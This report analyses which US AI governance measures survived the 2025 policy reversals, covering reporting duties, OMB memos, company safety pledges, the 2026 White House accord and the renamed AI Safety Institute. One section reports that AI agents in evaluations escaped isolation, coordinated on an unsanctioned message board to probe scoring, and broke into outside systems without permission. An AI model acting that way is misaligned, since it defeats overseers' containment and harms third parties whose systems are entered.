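# Which AI governance measures survived the 2025 US policy reversals

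## The measures in place in January 2025 and what the new administration reversed

AI governance is the rules, institutions and promises that governments and companies use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Between October 2022 and January 2025, the United States adopted many such measures. The federal government restricted sales of advanced chips to China, obtained safety pledges from the leading AI companies, opened an office to test their models and ordered them to report their largest training runs. It also helped start an international scientific assessment of AI and an international network of testing institutes. A few states passed their own laws.

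Congress wrote very few of the AI governance measures in place when Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. The new administration could therefore undo most of the federal measures without legislation, and it began that day. A fair number still survived, sometimes under a new name or for a new reason. They may have lasted because they had a basis in statute, because they served national security, or because industry had accepted them.

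These were the main measures on the day of the handover:

| Measure | Date | Issuer | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips for China | October 2022, wider from October 2023 | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce Department | Agency rules under an authorising statute |
| Company safety commitments | July 2023 and May 2024 | AI companies, at governments' request | Voluntary pledges |
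| Executive Order 14110 on AI | 30 October 2023 | President Biden | Executive order |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Commerce Department | Departmental office with no statute of its own |
| Bletchley Declaration, and the scientific assessment that began at the same summit | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | International declaration |
| Memos M-24-10 and M-24-18 on federal agencies' own AI | March and September 2024 | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Instructions to agencies, with a partial basis in statute |
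| Colorado's AI Act; California's law on disclosing training data | May and September 2024 | State legislatures | Mandating statutes, not yet in force |
| Reporting rule for large training runs | September 2024 | BIS | Proposed agency rule |
| International network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Non-binding joint statement |
| AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips | January 2025 | BIS | Agency rule, compliance not yet due |

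### Who can make and unmake each kind of measure

An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies. The president signs it, citing the legal authority for it, and the government's official gazette prints it under a number, as Ballotpedia's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) describes. A later president, acting alone, can revoke it in a day. When Trump promised in a newer order that AI companies' cooperation would stay voluntary, the law firm Linklaters (2026) reminded clients that the next order could change that.

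An executive order can bind a private company only under authority granted by a law. Often that law is an authorising statute, which permits an agency to act but lets it decide whether to do so and how strictly. Examples are the Defense Production Act of 1950 and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which underlies the chip export controls. Only Congress can repeal such a statute, but everything an agency did under it can be undone while the statute remains in force.

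Agencies use these powers mostly by writing rules. Normally an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then issues a final text with its reasons. It must repeat these steps to repeal the rule, unless a court strikes the rule down or Congress passes a resolution against it. Congress exempted export controls from the usual comment procedure, so BIS can tighten or loosen them quickly. An agency can also stop enforcing a rule well before repealing it. BIS did this with the AI diffusion rule in May 2025, when it had not yet issued the formal notice of rescission, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*.

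A mandating statute imposes a duty directly, without an official having to choose to act. It stands until the legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or a higher law overrides it. Colorado's AI Act is a mandating statute. A president cannot revoke a state law, so the administration later looked for ways to override such laws through federal power (preemption).

Voluntary pledges and international declarations are the easiest measures to make. A company can rewrite or abandon its pledge, though doing so hurts its reputation somewhat and may create legal risk if it misled customers. Ministers or heads of government sign declarations without parliamentary ratification, and a government that loses interest can ignore a declaration or decline to sign the next one.

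### The reversal, January to July 2025

Within hours of taking office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order is item (ggg) on the list, between one on Covid vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. Trump's stated grounds were diversity programmes, border policy, inflation and "climate extremism", none of them specific to AI. He treated Biden's national security memoranda more cautiously, giving the National Security Advisor 45 days to recommend which of them to rescind.

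Trump gave his AI-related reasons three days later, in Executive Order 14179. In the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described the earlier policies as barriers to innovation and called for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The new policy was to sustain and enhance American "global AI dominance". The order replaced 14110 as the central statement of federal AI policy, but it contains no comparable set of programmes and mostly deals with removing earlier measures. Three White House advisers were to review everything agencies had done under the old order, and agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of the new policy. OMB had 60 days to revise its two AI memos, and the advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan.

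The review mattered because revoking an order does not undo what agencies have already done under it. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) makes this point about the first-day revocation, and it explains why the reversal took months and was uneven. Biden had signed another AI order, on data centres and power supply, on 14 January 2025. It was not revoked until 23 July, according to notes to the U.S. Code.

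Vice President JD Vance presented the change of direction to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the delegates, saying he would talk about "AI opportunity" instead (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), from the law firm Mintz, lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and protecting workers as AI spreads. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. The Irish news site The Journal reported that 61 signatories, including China, had agreed that AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

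Britain did not sign either, but for rather different reasons. A spokesman for the prime minister complained of too little practical clarity on global governance and too little attention to national security, according to PBS's *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit*. The best guide to the American refusal is Vance's speech, which warned that heavy regulation could kill a young industry.

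The action plan followed on 23 July 2025. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to a charter from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026). The administration justified the plan as part of a race. The plan's introduction, reprinted in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan recommends policies but does not bind companies. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), published the same day, observed that the plan's value would depend on the orders and agency decisions that followed.

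Bullock also pointed to a section of the plan that seems inconsistent with the Paris speech. It covers federal evaluation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for national security risks such as cyberattack. Six months after the revocation, the White House was again recommending that the government examine powerful models for danger, but it now focused on foreign states, hackers and weapons rather than a broader range of dangers that included bias and consumer harm.

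### The duty to report large training runs

The most concrete measure lost with the revocation of Executive Order 14110 was a reporting requirement. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Commerce Secretary to require regular reports from any company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general-purpose model capable enough to pose a serious security risk. Companies had to describe their training activities and the security around them, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Those tests covered helping with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replication. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations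 and computing power.

Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty applied to any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also applied to any cluster with fast networking between its machines and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach the 10^26 threshold for models. Real clusters run below their maximum, so training would take longer.

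BIS began with a mandatory survey of the companies concerned on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required them to notify BIS every quarter of any such training or cluster planned for the next six months and to answer its questions within 30 days. The burden was small by the standards of federal regulation. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies crossed the thresholds, all of them rich, and that the work would total 5,000 hours a year. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, when the legal database AGORA collected its copy, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

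Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, and critics objected. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, contrasted this Cold War defence law with the order's worries about "societal harms" such as discrimination and job loss. BIS argued in its proposal that the Act lets the government demand information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. It said arms makers were already building AI into aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity tools, so the government needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could steal or misuse them. Requiring companies to report who owns which computing clusters fits that power comfortably. Whether the power extends to a company's safety tests is more arguable, though tests for bioweapons and hacking are the easiest to defend.

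No court ruling was needed to end the duty. The revocation left in place the Act and the 2012 order that gives Commerce these information-gathering powers. BIS could lawfully have sent out another survey in February 2025, but it was no longer instructed to do so. The duty had been backed by a defence statute and a detailed national-security case, and neither delayed its end, which suggests that a security rationale alone does not protect a measure.

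In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity, which revived part of the aim of Executive Order 14110. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in 14110, and describes a shift of concern from AI safety to AI security. Developers may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the order a notable turn from the administration's earlier approach, but noted that it expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order also doesn't require anyone to report training runs or computing clusters.

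### What the budget office kept

OMB's memos on how federal agencies use and buy AI fared much better. In April 2025 OMB rescinded both and issued two replacements, which the White House described as "[removing] unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" (quoted in ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance for the Federal Government's Use of AI*, 2025). The replacements kept a good part of the original restrictions.

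Under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, each agency still needs a chief AI officer, and most must still publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The memo merges its predecessor's separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety into one, "high-impact" AI. This category covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on either rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, keep a human in a position to intervene, and offer the people affected a human review and an appeal where appropriate. If the agency cannot control the risks, it must stop using the system.

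Brookings compared the old and new texts and found the continuity more striking than the change. The new text dropped election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent from the list of high-impact uses. The companion memo on purchasing added at least one protection: unless an agency expressly agrees, a vendor may not use government data that isn't public to train the models it sells.

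OMB's guidance survived when the reporting duty did not partly because the law required it. OMB acknowledges in a footnote that the AI in Government Act of 2020 "required the issuance of this memorandum", and a second statute requires the inventories. OMB could therefore rewrite its guidance but could not withdraw it without replacing it. This doesn't fully explain the memo's contents, since a thinner one would presumably have satisfied the law. It probably helped that the new memo draws on an order on trustworthy federal AI that Trump signed in 2020, and that the rules apply to government departments and affect AI companies only indirectly.

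### Grading what survived

A simple yes or no would misdescribe most of these cases, so each measure gets one of five grades for its state in December 2026:

- Kept: it does the same job for the same purpose, whatever its name.
- Kept with a changed purpose: the main activity continues, but officials now direct it at a different goal.
- Kept on paper only: the text or the office still exists, but nobody applies the text or does the work.
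- Replaced: it has gone, and a substantially different measure deals with the same problem.
- Dropped: it has gone, and nothing does its job.

The reporting duty counts as dropped. The 2026 order covers the cyber capabilities of models close to release, and companies can decline to take part.

Whether M-24-10, the old memo on agencies' use of AI, survived is harder to judge. OMB rescinded the whole memo and replaced it with one whose title puts "accelerating" and "innovation" before "governance". Its function is largely intact, however, because the same officers oversee much the same tests and assessments. Enforcement is weaker than the new memo's text suggests. Agencies were supposed to comply by 1 December 2024, but the new memo gave them until April 2026, in effect suspending a requirement already due. Chief AI officers can also waive individual safeguards, and the memo gives the public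 no enforceable rights.

Each measure is graded mainly on its function, with enforcement used to check whether anyone performs that function. On that basis, the memo was kept with a changed purpose. According to a White House fact sheet quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, chief AI officers, who had been "overseeing layers of bureaucracy", are now to be "change agents and AI advocates".

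## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

The AI companies' own safety pledges had an even weaker legal basis than the reporting duty. No statute required the pledges and no official could enforce them, so a new president had no legal requirement to revoke.

### The White House list of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden White House. All eight were non-binding, according to Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023).

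Most of the commitments concerned testing and openness. Each company promised to have its own staff and outside experts red-team new models before release, share what it learned about dangers with governments and competitors, protect its unreleased model weights, and give outsiders a way to report flaws. Each also promised to develop watermarks or similar markers for AI-generated audio and images. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) describes a further promise to publish "transparency reports" on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The last two promises, which were vaguer, were to prioritize research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

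Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, signed in September 2023. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. Elon Musk's xAI did not sign.

The commitments carried no penalties, and no inspector was assigned to check compliance. Some called for third-party oversight, according to the Associated Press's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), but the companies did not say who would provide it. If a company broke a commitment and misled its customers, the Federal Trade Commission could in principle pursue it for deception.

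### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. This group was more international, with Mistral of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China among its members. xAI also signed this time.

Unlike the White House list, the Seoul text included a rule for when to stop. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company would set thresholds, or levels of risk it considered intolerable without further safeguards, and explain how it would tell whether a model had reached one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

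Each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether its models had crossed them. Nobody could punish a company for breaking its commitments either. But the companies had promised to publish a document by a deadline, so outsiders could see which of them had kept that part of the promise.

### Why the revocation did not cancel the pledges

The first White House commitments came three months before Executive Order 14110, so revoking the order did not affect them. The companies had also said the 2023 commitments would last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and no such federal regulations took effect.

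In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed a page about the 2023 commitments from its website. Anthropic told the news site TechCrunch that it remained committed to them and would add a section to its site showing how its work matched them.

The companies came under less pressure to keep their promises in 2025. In July 2023 Biden's officials had presented the pledges as a first step and promised, in the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an executive order and an effort to pass bipartisan legislation. Companies therefore had reason to think that the law might soon require the same things of them, and that good behaviour might win them a say in the details. The federal reporting duty then required the largest developers to give the government their red-team results, which officials could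 compare with what the companies told the public. By February 2025 that duty was gone, and the vice president was warning other governments against heavy regulation. The remaining pressure came mostly from journalists, customers, researchers and the companies' testing agreements with the Commerce Department, and later from state laws that required large developers to publish a framework.

### How well the companies complied

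Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave credit only for conduct companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against about 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

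Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights well but disclose little about how, since the details would help thieves. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies making public commitments should also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify. Because the companies were scored only once, the results don't show whether compliance fell after January 2025.

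The Seoul deadline is a better test of that, because it came three weeks after the revocation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all of them among the twenty Seoul signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul summit, but Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, as the deadline arrived. The change of government in Washington evidently did not stop them. The other eight signatories, most of them based outside the United States, were not in METR's count.

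Companies found it harder to publish safety documents on time once they were releasing models every few months. xAI had only a draft framework ready for the Paris summit and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework in August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety information about it roughly three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. That reason is consistent with the 2023 list, which covered only models more powerful than the best then available, but it also shows that whether a commitment applies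 can depend on how a company describes its own model.

Changes to the frameworks matter more than late reports. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

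Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the model for many other companies' policies. In it, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures did not keep up. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model, so that the protections no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy went much further by dropping the unilateral promise to pause. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

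Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping alone would not have helped anyone while competitors were pressing ahead. The new policy also added regular published reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, and the company said it might still delay if it was leading the race and considered the danger of catastrophe significant. Kaplan's argument is serious, because a pause by the most cautious developer could hand the lead to a less cautious one. But it applies to any company that signed at Seoul, and each of them promised not to build a model that it could not make safe, with no exception for cases where competitors built one.

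The Seoul commitments still count as kept because the leading developers continue to write, publish and apply frameworks for the purpose they agreed on in 2024, although some of those frameworks now constrain them less.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

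Anthropic then reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta reported a testing incident of its own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The 2023 list barely covered such failures. Its testing commitments mostly concerned what people might do with a model after release, whereas these models caused damage during the companies' own tests.

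By September the incidents had become a political problem. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Voters in many places were also angry about new data centres, and midterm elections were due on 3 November.

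Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September, citing the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts. They called recent voluntary promises of transparency a step forward but said these would fall short without binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits.

### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

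On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed another voluntary agreement, a one-page text titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign, although Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch that day.

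The accord has "four layers of controls and audits", and the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is fairly specific about who checks whom:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. It pays attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
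- **An internal checking team.** Other staff make sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the same controls are working.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and see that the company deals with what they find.

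Banks have long organised their risk controls in a similar way. The accord's hacking clause is the clearest sign that the summer's break-ins prompted it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves room for lawmakers to make the four steps binding later, as Mascellino reported. For now the accord creates no regulatory requirements and no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding" and gave a commercial reason for the companies to comply. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said, adding that they would be policing each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

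Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, drew the opposite conclusion from the same commercial stakes. He asked the Senate that day whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves when they could maximise the value of their shares instead. Both men have a point. A major accident could ruin a company, which gives it a reason to prevent one. But a competitor's faster release costs it money this quarter, and the harm from an accident may fall mostly on people who own no shares in it. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, argued similarly in Rugaber and colleagues' report that the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions, and that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

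People involved in the accord disagreed about how much it had achieved. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president.

### The accord compared with the 2023 list

Some of the accord's steps were things that the companies already did or had promised before, as Rugaber and colleagues noted. Set against the eight commitments of 2023, however, the accord has surprisingly little in common with them:

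| Commitment of July 2023 | Counterpart in the accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Internal and external red-team testing before release | Partial: continuous internal monitoring, with an outside assessment of the company's controls |
| Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | Partial: regular meetings between companies to develop standards |
| Protecting unreleased model weights | None |
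| Helping outsiders find and report flaws | None |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | None |
| Public reports on capabilities, limits and suitable uses | None: reports go to a committee of the board |
| Research on social risks, including bias and privacy | None |
| Building AI to address major social problems | None |
| *No equivalent* | Controls to stop models from hacking or entering systems without authorisation |
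| *No equivalent* | An internal team that checks the controls |
| *No equivalent* | Oversight by independent directors |

The accord is stronger than the 2023 list on what happens inside a company. It covers training as well as release and makes specific people responsible for finding and fixing problems. An auditor with access to a company's systems could also learn far more than researchers who score its public statements.

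The accord is weaker on public disclosure. Its auditors report to directors, and no one has to publish their findings. Wang and colleagues could grade the 2023 promises, however imperfectly, because those promises included public disclosure. Anyone repeating this exercise with the accord would have to rely on whatever the companies chose to release. The accord also lacks the Seoul commitments' thresholds and their promise not to build a model that a company cannot make safe.

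The new agreement drops bias, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content but keeps cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, in line with the administration's wider shift. Nobody formally withdrew the 2023 list, and several signatories still test their models and publish reports much as they promised. But the White House now relies on the new agreement, which is substantially different, to deal with the same problem, so this report counts the 2023 list as replaced.

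### What has happened since

There is little public evidence so far of how the companies are carrying out the accord. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the text names no auditors. The text also leaves open how much access an auditor would get. Those details will largely determine whether the outside assessments are useful, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

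On the day of the signing, Trump said that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). This may be the promised committee, but its members could not use the accord to compel a company to do anything.

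In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Companies have continued to sign new pledges. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that endorsed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the principles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Companies are evidently still willing to make voluntary promises without pressure from Washington. The endorsements are weaker evidence that companies will keep those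 promises, since signing requires little of them.

### The Senate bill blocked on the same day

While the executives were at the White House, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia tried to pass a binding alternative. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Its main terms appear in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026):

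- Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release.
- They would have to put safety plans in place.
- They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

Trump's June order on cybersecurity, by contrast, left early access to the developers' choice.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. The Senate therefore never voted on the bill, and his objection doesn't show whether a majority would have supported it.

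Cruz objected to Warner's bill but did not argue that voluntary promises were enough. He said he shared the concerns about safety and was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. He said Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also said any federal standard must deal with the "patchwork of state laws". This second objection is a large obstacle to a compromise, since ARI and its allies had urged the Senate to let states go beyond federal rules.

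Cruz's negotiations were not going well either. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that morning that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' "statement of principles" but did not commit to any legislation. At least one Republican senator, Josh Hawley of Missouri, wanted mandatory testing of frontier models before release, on national-security grounds.

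Two days after Cruz's objection, Warner said he would keep pushing the bill but expected Congress to be away until after the midterms (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

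## The US AI Safety Institute and its successors

Warner's proposed safety board would have joined an office that the Commerce Department already runs to test frontier models. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. The office still tests models before release, but it can't require anyone to act on the results.

### From the Safety Institute to CAISI

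The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, at the British summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* reports a first budget of $10 million in March 2024 and lists Elizabeth Kelly as the first director. By the end of 2024, more than 280 outside organisations had joined a consortium to help with the institute's work.

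In 2023 the leading AI companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models, but didn't specify who. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute this role. By the time Trump took office, the institute had, among other work, run a joint pre-deployment test with its British counterpart and released a second public draft of its guidelines, according to a list that NIST keeps.

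The revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not close the institute, because Commerce could keep it without the order, but for some months it was unclear whether Commerce wanted to. Kelly left in February 2025, and the vice president was telling foreign governments that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the office went through significant changes at the start of Trump's term and that people expected it to shift its focus from safety to acceleration.

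In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The July 2025 action plan assigned CAISI work with American developers, and the center began to evaluate Chinese models, starting with several from DeepSeek. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place after the name change, although CAISI later renegotiated both.

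### What left the mission and what entered it

The institute's original mission was to advance the science of AI safety. The current mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, doesn't include the word "safety". That title is the office's third name, which it had adopted by 12 October 2026 and which includes Trump's term for AI, "Super Intelligence".

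CAISI keeps much of the institute's earlier work. It is to sign voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate their models and help write guidelines and voluntary standards. Its evaluations, however, are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Bias, other harms to society and the possibility that people might lose control of an AI system are not mentioned, though "such as" leaves some room for the last of these.

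CAISI has two new kinds of task. It assesses how capable foreign rivals' AI systems are, how widely people are adopting them, and whether they contain backdoors or serve as channels for foreign influence. It must also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". This is an odd assignment for a testing laboratory, and it gives CAISI a stake in the commercial success of the companies whose models it tests.

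AI adoption had moved to the top of CAISI's agenda well before the second renaming. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI. The first two were spreading AI through the American economy and promoting American AI abroad. The other three were tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries.

The second renaming seems to have changed little beyond the vocabulary. The mission statement now has "SI" where one would expect "AI", yet it still refers to the Department of Defense, which Trump's June 2026 order calls the Department of War. The office's recent work is somewhat broader than its mission. After the summer's break-ins, it published key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models, which is close to what the old institute would have called safety.

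### How a test under the agreements works

A developer gives the office access to a model before its public release, and the office may continue studying it afterward. Office staff measure what the model can do in areas where misuse could threaten national security. They can bring in the Energy and Homeland Security departments or the intelligence agencies to help design and run the tests, but the evaluations the office leads itself are unclassified.

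CAISI's evaluation results go to the developer, as feedback, and to the government. In May 2026, CAISI said its new agreements supported information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding in government of what AI can do, MeriTalk reported. It did not list informing the public as a purpose. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, but NIST's public list contains only a handful of assessments of particular models.

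Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, points out that no one in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. It also notes that the safety documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by the UK's institute but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or its findings may have stayed private. Outsiders can't tell which, and this is a drawback of confidential testing even when the testers are good. Transformer rates CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

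### A published evaluation: GLM-5.2

Most of CAISI's public evaluations are of Chinese models. Zhipu, the Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments and is known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so CAISI could evaluate it without an agreement with Zhipu. CAISI finished its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, and NIST released the findings on 17 July.

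CAISI ran its own evaluations and placed the model on the same scale as the most capable American and Chinese models. On this scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten (NIST, 2026). If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it would solve it about 91% of the time, and a model 200 points above it about 76% of the time. NIST shows 95% confidence intervals around the scores, so readers can see which gaps might be noise.

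CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025. The gap was smaller on cyber tasks, where it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February 2026.

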